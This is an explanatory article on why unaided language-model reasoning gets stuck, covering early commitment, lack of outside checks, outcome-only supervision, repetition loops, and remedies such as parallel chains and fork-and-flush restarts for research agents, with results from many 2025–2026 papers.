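# Why language models reasoning without help get stuck: local optima, missing outside checks and unsupervised steps

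## What does it mean for a language model to reason unaided?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question a fragment at a time, and most recent models write out their reasoning at length before answering. A model reasons unaided when it has only the question and its own writing to work from, with no search engine, calculator, proof checker or second model. Unaided models can now carry out derivations from current physics research, but they still fail, and three problems explain many of the failures. A model can settle on a poor line of thought and stay with it. It has nothing outside its own text to check a claim against. And its training usually graded only the final answer, not the steps leading to it.

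### From tokens to reasoning models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens so far through a stack of layers, each a large block of arithmetic, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning in these models as many repetitions of this loop. Each draw depends on the text so far and on the model's parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training. A model can write that its last line was wrong and take another route, but the basic loop doesn't erase anything, so the wrong line stays in the text and continues to influence later draws.

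The chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. It helps because each written step becomes input for the next. Computing 17 × 24 in a single pass through the layers is hard, but once the model has written "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", it only has to add the two results.

A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, describes a design called recurrent depth, in which a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model produces any text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses it. Raschka, who writes on model architectures, thinks the report is very likely right but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. A model built this way still reasons unaided if it receives nothing from outside, but the design is relevant to faithfulness, the degree to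 which the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

At first, people got chains of thought by asking models for them. A reasoning model is one whose developers trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make text like the successful attempts more probable and text like the failed ones less probable. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward but deducts from successful attempts for the computation they used. Nobody has to write model solutions for the steps. Habits such as rechecking a line or starting over can emerge because attempts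 containing them reach the right answer more often.

In 2022 researchers showed that prompting a model to work step by step raised its accuracy substantially with no further training. In 2023 others added a tree search, in which the model proposes several possible next thoughts, these are scored, and the search expands the promising ones. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) dates the shift to reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, an open model of comparable performance, in January 2025. By 2026 attention had shifted to agents, which are models that work with tools for hours. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) allowed its agents up to eight hours on most problems, and it lists the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among the open questions that agents have solved.

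### What counts as help

Ke and colleagues distinguish a standalone model from a single agent, which is one model with tools, and from a multi-agent system, in which several models exchange messages. Retrieval tools add documents to the model's text. Code execution returns a number that a machine computed, which the model alone would have had to predict. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. In a multi-agent system, the help is another model's criticism or its share of the work. In each case, the model receives information partway through the task that it did not write, and whether this happens is a workable test of whether a model has help.

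By that test, many products called models are aided. Chandra and colleagues avoid the confusion by using "agent" for a language model together with its harness, the surrounding software that gives it access to tools. Companies use "model" more loosely in their announcements. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents a model whose headline abilities include browsing and operating a computer, both of which need a harness. OpenAI notes under the results that scores may differ from what ChatGPT users get because the prompts and available tools differ.

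The harness can matter a lot even when it supplies no new facts. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark...*, compared two results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. What the adapter carried over was the model's own earlier thinking. (Neither score is an unaided one, since the games respond to every move.)

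*TheoPhysEval* should be read with the same care, although it is otherwise one of the better measures of current ability. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished calculations, each typically a day's work or less for a world expert. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, got 49 right at an average cost of under three dollars. It could search the web and write and run scripts. In a second track, with scripts but no web search, it got 46. Both results are therefore aided. Each also comes from a single run, and only final answers were graded. With full access, Astra missed only a problem asking for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, which no other agent solved either. Several more of its answers looked wrong at first, until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

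*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 43 problems that change a condition in a published physics paper and require the model to work out what follows. A solution counts only if every part is right. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, fully solved 32 of the 43 (74.4%) from the problem statement alone, and 34 (79.1%) with symbolic computation and retrieval. With these tools, DeepSeek v4 Pro improved from 24 to 33, while GLM-5.2 barely changed, going from 14 to 13. Across the five models tested, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. The two settings also differed in how much computation and interaction they involved, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, solved nearly as many problems without tools as with them.

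### One algebra problem, three gaps

A small problem shows how the failures differ. Any current reasoning model will solve it, but it is still a useful example because an error in solving it can be written on one line, unlike an error in black-hole physics.

The equation x² − 6x + 4 = 0 has two roots, p and q. Find p² + q².

The clean solution starts by writing the equation with roots p and q as (x − p)(x − q) = 0, which expands to x² − (p + q)x + pq = 0. Matching coefficients with the original equation gives p + q = 6 and pq = 4, so p² + q² = (p + q)² − 2pq = 36 − 8 = 28.

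Suppose instead that the chain of thought starts by assuming that the roots are whole numbers. The model looks for two whole numbers with product 4 and sum 6, but 1 and 4 add up to 5, and 2 and 2 add up to 4. So it rechecks the arithmetic, tries negative numbers, and goes through the pairs again. Each step is reasonable given the assumption, but none removes it, and the actual roots are 3 + √5 and 3 − √5. Early commitment means settling on an approach near the start, so that later text rarely changes it. *TheoPhysEval* reports a similar case, in which GLM 5.3 wrongly asserted that one problem was equivalent to another, both with and without web access. In a set of linked problems, the same model made an early sign error that spread through the set. The model had tools in both cases, so they illustrate the failure but don't show how often it happens unaided.

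The second gap appears if the model starts sensibly but misremembers the theorem about roots, writes that their product is −4, and gets 36 + 8 = 44. Every later step follows correctly from the bad one, so rereading the working for slips finds nothing. The model could rederive the rule by multiplying out the brackets, and a good model often will, but it can't do this when the theorem has a fifty-page proof. An outside program can check the answer without using the theorem, by solving the equation numerically. It finds roots of about 5.236 and 0.764, whose squares add up to 28 rather than 44.

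In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that a model must compress what it stores because it has finitely many parameters, and that compression damages arbitrary facts such as dates and constants most. Their argument implies that some facts must be damaged, but it does not show how much any particular model misremembers. The physics results suggest that the best models retain a great deal. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 *TheoPhysEval* problems with web search and the same number without it, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Lee and colleagues use the term "knowledge bottleneck" for the point where a model lacks the information it needs and further thinking does not help.

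Now suppose the model misremembers the other half of the theorem and writes p + q = −6. It computes (−6)² − 2 × 4 = 28, which is the correct answer even though p + q = −6 is false. Training that scores only the final answer gives this attempt the full reward, and so makes the false rule a little more likely next time. If the next problem is to find p³ + q³, which equals (p + q)³ − 3pq(p + q), the false rule gives −144 instead of the correct 144.

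This third gap affects tests as well as training. Chandra and colleagues chose answers that are hard to guess, so models are rarely right by luck, but they didn't check the derivations. Zhang and colleagues did, using a separate set of 63 problems that ask for derivations of published results. GPT-5.6 Sol got 31 parts wrong, and 20 of those were incomplete or unsupported, including results stated without the derivation the problem asked for. A grader who checked only the final answers could easily have passed some of them.

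### Measuring a partial solution

To say that a chain of thought has gone wrong at some point, one needs a measure of how things stood at that point. Lee and colleagues use state value. They stop a chain partway, keep everything written so far, and have the model continue from there many times. If 4 of 16 continuations reach the correct answer, the value of that state is 4/16 = 0.25. In symbols, with N continuations whose final answers are a₁ to a_N and a correct answer y*,

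V(s) = (number of n for which aₙ = y*) / N.

In the algebra problem, the value should be high just after "p + q = 6 and pq = 4" and much lower just after "the roots are whole numbers". Each value is estimated from a sample of continuations, so low values need careful interpretation. If the model succeeds from a given state 5% of the time, 16 continuations will include no successes about 44% of the time. The model may therefore still be able to succeed from a state whose estimated value is zero.

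Pass@k is a related measure that starts from the problem alone. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability 0.25, then pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. Treating this as an improvement over 0.25 assumes that someone can tell which of the eight answers is correct.

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer or step, whether a program, a proof checker, a person or a model. In best-of-N, the system samples N answers and returns the one the verifier scores highest. This uses more test-time compute (computation while answering, as opposed to during training) in the hope of a better result. If 90% of batches contain a correct answer and the verifier selects a correct answer in 60% of all batches, the generation-verification gap is 30 percentage points. A false acceptance occurs when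 a verifier approves a wrong answer or step. The faulty answer keys in *TheoPhysEval* caused the opposite error, in which correct answers were rejected. A model that scores its own samples is still reasoning unaided, and its scores come from the same parameters as its mistakes.

Outcome supervision is training feedback on the final answer only, so the attempt with p + q = −6 gets full marks. Process supervision is feedback on each intermediate step, which would catch the false line. This feedback can come from people or from a process reward model, a model trained to score steps. Outcome supervision became the usual choice partly because it is cheaper. Ke and colleagues describe step-by-step solutions annotated by people as prohibitively expensive to collect, while comparing a final answer with a key costs almost nothing.

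### Two senses of "local optimum"

People often say that a model stuck on a wrong idea is in a local optimum. The term comes from search procedures that try to raise a score. In the strict sense, it means a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Suppose seven candidate solutions in a row score 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 9 and 6, and a search starts at the first and moves only to a better neighbour. It moves to the 5, which is a local optimum, and stops because the neighbours score only 2 and 3. To reach the 9, it would have to pass through lower scores first.

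The strict sense of "local optimum" applies to methods that climb a score. Reinforcement learning makes small changes to the parameters to raise the average reward, and some tree searches rate partial solutions and keep the best ones. An ordinary chain of thought does not climb a score. The model repeatedly draws a probable next token without comparing the state value before a sentence with the state value after it, so it can write a line that ruins its chances without the procedure detecting the drop.

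Applied to a chain of thought, "local optimum" loosely means that the model keeps returning to the same wrong answer. Small revisions lead back to that answer, as with the whole-number roots, and reaching the correct one requires a different opening. The usual remedy for a stuck hill-climbing search is to restart it from another point. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to discard the text and sample again from the prompt. Whether that helps depends on how often the new attempt opens differently.

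## Why does a single line of reasoning stay on a wrong path?

A language model generates text one token at a time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, which can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose a solution can start with token A, which has probability 0.6, or token B, which has probability 0.4. The best continuation after A has probability 0.5, for a total of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The best continuation after B has probability 0.9, for a total of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A, even though the best sequence starting with B is more probable.

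A search that found a more likely sequence could still return a wrong answer. This is because the model's probabilities reflect what text tends to come next, and a common mistake can be more probable than a correct derivation.

The usual alternative to greedy decoding is sampling, in which a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, while at temperature 1 it draws each token in proportion to its probability, so 40% of attempts in the example would open with B. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.6 on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming, using three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. Sampling raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 71.6% to 78.5% and that of Skywork-OR1-32B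 from 76.9% to 83.0%. QwQ-32B scored about 82% with both methods.

Sampling still leaves the model with one token at each position. Soft thinking could avoid this by feeding the model a weighted mixture of the candidate tokens, but Wu and colleagues found that models still mostly follow one of them. Across nearly a million steps by QwQ-32B, the prediction after the mixture was usually almost identical to the one after the top token alone. When they mixed two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, both left traces in the first few layers, but those of the weaker token faded in the later layers.

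### How an error becomes evidence for itself

Since each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole chain of thought is a product. For a question x and tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

A language model predicts each token by taking the earlier tokens as given, whether or not they are true. In training text, a statement that an equation has whole-number roots is usually followed by a search for whole numbers. Writing that assumption down therefore makes steps that depend on it more probable, and each of those steps makes the next one more probable still.

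*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an example in which a model must sort the list [3,1,4,2,5] by swapping neighbours. The first swap correctly gives [1,3,4,2,5]. The model then swaps the 3 and the 4, which should give [1,4,3,2,5], but it writes [1,4,2,3,5]. Next, it correctly swaps the third and fourth entries of this incorrect list.

Reasoning models can break the pattern by going back, but how often this works has to come from experiments.

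### How much the opening decides

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, had a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, continue its own failed attempts at problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of attempts that had ended in wrong answers, and the model continued from each of these openings 16 times. Accuracy fell as the failed opening got longer, even when the model had ample room left to write. Wen and colleagues call this tunnel vision and conclude that flawed early tokens lock the model into a poor path.

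The result doesn't quite establish that, because arithmetic alone predicts some decline. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and after 400 tokens half of its attempts have a state value of 0.7 and the rest have 0.3. The weaker attempts produce 70% of the failures, so a new continuation from the first 400 tokens of a failed attempt succeeds 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, down from 50%. In general, if v is the state value at the start and Var(V) is the variance of the state value across attempts after t tokens, the expected accuracy when continuing from the first t tokens of a failed attempt is v − Var(V)/(1 − v). The decline therefore measures how much of the outcome the first t tokens have settled, and even a model that often caught its mistakes would show some decline.

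Hard problems can also dominate a collection of failed openings, because they produce more failed attempts than easy ones. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,147 problems that it almost always solves, with at least 121 correct answers in 128 attempts. For each problem, the model continued from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of one of its rare wrong attempts. Accuracy tended to fall from near 100% towards zero as the opening grew, and from some openings in between the model succeeded about half the time. The difficulty of the problems can't explain this drop, since the model almost always solves them when it starts from scratch.

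Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, measured the effect of the first step in somewhat larger models. They sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME questions, treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and then made the model answer from that step alone. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the full chains were 40% less accurate when the first step led to a wrong answer than when it led to a right one. The gap was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it.

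A second experiment by Liao and colleagues comes closer to showing cause. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and put the rest at the start of a new chain. In one version, they also changed any remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. The 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time without this change and 28.5% of the time with it. Qwen3-8B reached it 71.4% of the time without the change and 37.0% with it.

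Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and scale may help. Liao and colleagues built a test of 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step from which two smaller models had failed to recover. Most of the eight open models they tried lost between 3.7% and 11.4% in accuracy when they had to start from the flawed step, but the strongest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost none.

The first token can matter too, though it seems to affect the style of the reasoning more than the answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that chains opening with "Okay" or "Alright" backtrack more, run much longer and do better on mathematics tests. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, replaced the first token of a chain but kept the next 199, to test whether the first token acts only through the words right after it. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on grade-school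 problems, changing a long-winded opener to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

Liu and colleagues traced the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. A tenth of the positions in a chain accounted for about 69–82% of the first token's effect on later predictions. When the researchers blocked attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the difference in length between chains starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" shrank by 51–96%. They tested only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but the result shows that a token can influence text hundreds of tokens later without acting through the words in between.

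### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Studies define early commitment differently. *TopoBench* (2026), a set of hard puzzles, counts a wrong opening move as premature commitment if the model builds on it for several more steps, even if it backtracks later. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of commitment in the token probabilities. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, and the warning signs are concentrated near the start. In what the paper calls persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and the warning signs build up until the end.

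Their main signals are simple to compute. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. For the choice between A and B above, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms) and the margin is 0.2. If A had probability 0.95 and B had 0.05, the entropy would be 0.20 and the margin 0.90. Thoria and colleagues took the average and the maximum of entropy, margin and three related signals over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the whole chain. They left out anything written after the final answer. They then used a standard statistical classifier to predict from these numbers which chains had ended in a wrong answer.

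Thoria and colleagues call a failure committed when the classifier does best with an early stretch of text and gets worse as it receives more. The length that works best marks the commitment point. They call the failure persistent uncertainty when the classifier does best with the whole chain. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B gave one of the clearest committed results, on programming problems. The classifier scored 0.43 with the first 256 tokens and 0.37 with the whole chain, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores the failure rate. Llama 3.1 8B showed persistent uncertainty on competition mathematics, where the classifier scored 0.82 with the whole chain and lower with every shorter stretch.

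Of 23 combinations of model and test, 14 were committed and nine were persistent. Each label describes a model on a particular test, so it can't classify a single attempt. GPT-4o was persistent on competition mathematics but weakly committed on graduate-level science questions.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but their definitions guaranteed 14 of those successes. They labelled a case committed only if an early stretch of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain, and then counted that same result as a success. Of the nine persistent cases, six matched the prediction and three showed too small a difference to judge. Choosing the best of six lengths also makes a peak easier to find, and averaging over a long chain can dilute an early signal whether or not the model has committed to anything. The pooled advantage of the early text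 was only 0.013. The results still show that, in the committed cases, a few hundred to a couple of thousand tokens usually predicted failure about as well as the whole chain did.

The method also requires a test on which the model fails roughly 15–60% of the problems, because a lower rate leaves too few failures to learn from and a higher one adds too much noise. A model that misses one problem in 50, as GPT-6 Astra did on *TheoPhysEval* with tools, would need a harder test. The researchers tested no Claude models because the method also requires access to token probabilities.

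Majority voting, in which the system samples several chains and returns the most common answer, usually fails to correct an error that the model commits to in most of its chains. Suppose each chain is right 40% of the time. If the other 60% spreads evenly over six different wrong answers, the right answer wins a vote of 15 chains about four times in five. If the whole 60% falls on one wrong answer, the right answer wins only 21% of the time, and adding more chains lowers that percentage. The wrong answer also looks confirmed, because on average nine of the 15 chains agree on it.

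A model often doesn't repeat the same wrong commitment when it reasons through a question again. Gemma 4 31B was classed as weakly committed on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It failed 43 of 198 questions with a single chain of reasoning, but only 20 of 196 with a vote among 15 chains. Disagreement among the chains also predicted failure far better than signals from a single chain did, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42 respectively. Many of the model's wrong turns evidently differed from one chain to the next.

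### Why models recover from some errors

Models can also recover from a bad start, sometimes very reliably. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or division in place of multiplication, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the models solved.

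| Model | Grade-school problems, no error | With inserted error | Competition problems, no error | With inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost very little, while the smallest model in the table lost most of its accuracy. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since QwQ, which was trained as a reasoning model, did better than two ordinary models with more than twice as many parameters. But when the opening came from a different model, QwQ's score on the grade-school problems fell to 24.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that its self-checking depends on a familiar style of text.

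Whether a model recovers also depends on the kind of error. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution says 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B corrects this error, since the right figure is in the question a few lines earlier. The assumption that an equation's roots are whole numbers contradicts nothing in the question, so the model has to do more mathematics to find the error.

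Silver and colleagues point out that inserted errors may be unrealistically easy to catch, because the model would probably not have made them. A model's own errors are often continuations to which it assigned a high probability. When it reworks the step, it may well do so again, so reviewing its own work can confirm the first answer. This would explain how DeepSeek-R1 can overcome a swapped operator while other models struggle with their own failed openings, but the experiments used different models and problems, so comparing them can't establish the size of the effect.

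Training can also improve recovery. Kim and colleagues trained their small model to continue from its failed openings, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems. The trained model lost less accuracy after a misleading start. It also gained slightly less from a correct one, presumably because it had become more likely to abandon any earlier reasoning.

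Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in 2026 models, at least on visual tasks. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on interactive spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, 32.0%. The open-weight models rarely corrected a wrong belief formed early in their reasoning, and more often invented evidence for it. They did so even with outside feedback, since each new screenshot showed them the result of their last move.

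### Repetition loops

A model is most visibly stuck when it writes the same thing over and over. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student model trained on text written by its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, while the teacher looped in 4%. If the student had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would have looped no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues look for the cause of the extra looping in what the student failed to learn.

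One proposed mechanism is a kind of hedging. Suppose the training text takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn, but the correct step depends on the details of the problem, and the model can't distinguish it from n − 1 alternatives. It therefore splits the 70% evenly, giving each of the n options a probability of 0.7/n. With n = 5, this is 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for restating. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so it restates the fact, returns to the same choice and restates the fact again.

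The other mechanism involves smaller errors that persist. One model had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and repeated the same mistake several times. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a small network to search a maze with five equally likely corridors. The network should have had no favourite, but its slight preferences lasted from one visit to the next. Its top choice at the junction stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits, and with greedy decoding it found the goal only 44% of the time.

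A little randomness raised the maze network's accuracy to about 99%. It helped less in the version of the maze where the correct step was hard to learn. There, sampling at temperature 1 gave 72% accuracy, and the paths were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Loops also become harder to leave the longer they last, because repetition raises the probability the model assigns to repeating again.

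Most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, so these rates overstate how often ordinary users see them. But greedy decoding is still common in tests of programming ability. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) used greedy decoding to test seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. Of the responses that reached this limit without producing an answer, 94% contained a loop. Such failures were much rarer in the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters than in the one with 8 billion.

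### Parallel attempts as a remedy

If the opening of a chain has so much influence on its answer, a natural remedy is to start several chains. Wen and colleagues found that their small model's accuracy on AIME levelled off as a single chain grew longer, and that majority voting across several chains did better with the same total number of tokens. They then trained models to write several chains separately and combine them into one answer. With eight chains, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose by 12.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with a single chain. The gains over majority voting were smaller, at 4.3% and 2.0%, so most of the improvement came from using several chains.

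Another approach lets the model decide when to branch. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to pause, follow several paths and summarise them before continuing. The model scored 8.4% higher than one trained to reason in a single line. Early in training it branched to explore different solutions, but later it mostly used the branches to check an answer it already had. Its best score on AIME 2025 was 25.6%, which is weak by current standards, but stronger models use the idea too. Zheng and colleagues note that Google partly credited parallel thinking for Gemini's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

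A system can also drop bad openings before using much compute on them. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with a process reward model, and finished only the 16 with the highest scores. A majority vote over those 16 was about as accurate as one over all 64. But this method relies on the reward model, so the reasoning is no longer unaided.

All of these methods rely on the attempts going wrong in different ways. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this by returning to the last valid step before an error and sampling new continuations from there. Some reached the correct answer, which means the original chain had gone wrong by chance. Other failures persisted across the new continuations, and a larger vote in those cases would mostly have collected more copies of the same mistake.

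## Why do long open-ended searches settle on one kind of idea?

Research agents work for hours or days on problems that usually leave room for a better solution, such as packing shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. Many of them settle on one kind of idea and spend most of their budget refining it, even though they can run code and get an exact score for each attempt. Being unable to check their work therefore can't be the only reason language models get stuck.

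### The loop of proposing, scoring and revising

In each round, the agent writes or edits a program, submits it for a score, and uses the result to decide what to change next. Unlike an ordinary chain of thought, this loop tries to raise a score, so it can reach something close to a local optimum in the strict sense, although the agent can still discard the program and write a different one.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied this loop on 13 tasks, including scheduling jobs on machines, breaking a cipher and tracing groundwater pollution to its source. Runs typically took between 5 and 107 hours, depending on the task, and cost roughly $60 to $1,000 in model use. The agents used GPT-5.6 Terra on eleven tasks and GPT-5.5 on the other two. Between rounds, an agent kept its workspace (the files it had produced) and its chat history, which contained its earlier reasoning.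 When the history grew long, the software replaced it with a summary.

On one task, adapted from a programming contest, Cai and colleagues ran the same agent eight times from the same starting point. Each run's best score fell between 68.3 and 100.0. Every run stopped improving for long stretches, and a lot of further computation didn't close the gaps between runs. The weaker runs fell short of what the model could do, since the same model did much better in other runs guided by the same exact scoring.

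### A map of the solutions

Cai and colleagues mapped up to 51 submitted programs from each run to see whether the runs had settled on different ideas. A language model first rewrote each program as a description of its algorithm, so that shared variable names or formatting wouldn't make two programs look alike. The same model read three descriptions at a time and ranked the pairs by how similar their approaches were. A standard statistical procedure then placed the programs on a flat map so that the distances between them agreed with as many of these rankings as possible.

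The map of the contest task had five clusters, which Cai and colleagues call idea basins. Each run mostly stayed near its early ideas, even after the software summarised the run's chat history.

The maps are only as good as the model's judgments of similarity. Cai and colleagues set aside a fifth of these judgments when building the maps for five tasks. The maps predicted 85% of the set-aside judgments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for predictions based only on which run had produced each program. This shows that the maps represent the model's judgments well, but since all the judgments came from the same model, it doesn't show that a human expert would group the programs in the same way. On the scheduling task, the clusters overlapped and runs moved freely between them, so Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions from that map. The differences in final scores don't depend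 on any of the maps.

### Copying the files and clearing the chat

The remedy in *Fork-and-Flush* combines several attempts with a fresh start:

1. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6% of the total budget.
2. The agent with the highest score becomes the leader and works alone until the whole process has used a third of the budget.
3. The software copies the leader's files to four new agents with empty chat histories, and each again gets about 6% of the budget.
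4. The best of the four becomes the new leader, and the software drops the others.
5. Steps 3 and 4 happen again at two-thirds of the budget, and the last leader uses up what remains.

The three rounds with four agents use about 72% of the budget (3 × 4 × 6%), so the winning line of work gets 46%, compared with 100% for a single run and 25% for each of four separate runs.

The table compares average scores at equal budgets. Each task has its own scale, so the last row rescales the scores so that the lowest run on a task is 0 and the highest is 1.

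| Task | Single run | Best of four runs | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes | 88.56 | 90.73 | 94.41 |
| AHC014 (programming contest) | 23.71 | 20.66 | 57.46 |
| Placing relay stations | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Breaking a cipher | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| All 13 tasks, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on every task except the cipher, where a single run solved about 155 of 200 instances and fork-and-flush about 145. The rescaled average shows that fork-and-flush usually ended near the top of the range that any method reached, but it doesn't show how large the improvements were. The gain on relay stations is only 0.22 points, but rescaling enlarges it because all the runs on that task scored nearly the same.

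Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the remedy separately on 11 of the tasks. The rescaled average was 0.45 for a single run, 0.55 when they only cleared the chat, 0.57 when they only copied the run into four agents, and 0.71 when they did both. The parts didn't help on every task. Clearing the chat alone lowered the average on the packing task from 88.56 to 85.91, but raised the average on another contest task from 123.47 to 160.80, above the full method's 129.74. With about five runs of each version per task, some of these differences may be due to chance.

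Clearing the chat probably helps because earlier text makes similar text more likely, which is also why a failed opening hurts a single chain of thought. An agent without the history has to work out from the files what to do next, and it may read them differently. In one run of the packing task, three of four new agents stayed close to the program they inherited. The fourth made a jump on the map 43 times as long as the typical step in a single run, and the final score was 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. A second way of drawing the map shortened the jump to about ten typical steps, still more than twice the longest step in any single run.

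Asking for a new idea had less effect. In the later rounds, two of the four agents were told to choose a fundamentally different approach. One or the other of them won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction made no difference. This counts only wins, so the instructed agents may have tried newer ideas that needed more time than they had.

### Different solutions, same principle

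A search can keep producing new solutions without producing new ideas. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes candidates, which are concrete solutions, from principles, which are the design ideas that families of candidates share. For a program that runs on a graphics chip, one principle is to split the data into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. Changing the block size gives a new candidate with the same principle.

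The probability of the next candidate x, given the history H of the search, is then a sum over principles p:

P(x | H) = Σ P(p | H) × P(x | p, H).

Ran and colleagues call it principle-level collapse when the weights P(p | H) concentrate on a few principles and stop changing. The candidates within those principles can still vary.

They look for three signs of collapse in a run:

- **A gap.** The best result is well short of one that somebody has already achieved. For graphics-chip programs, this means taking at least twice as long as an expert's program.
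- **Narrowing.** The best candidates share very few principles.
- **A plateau.** The run makes almost no further progress although at least 30% of the budget remains.

A run with all three signs counts as strong support for collapse. A run with the gap and one other sign usually counts as limited support.

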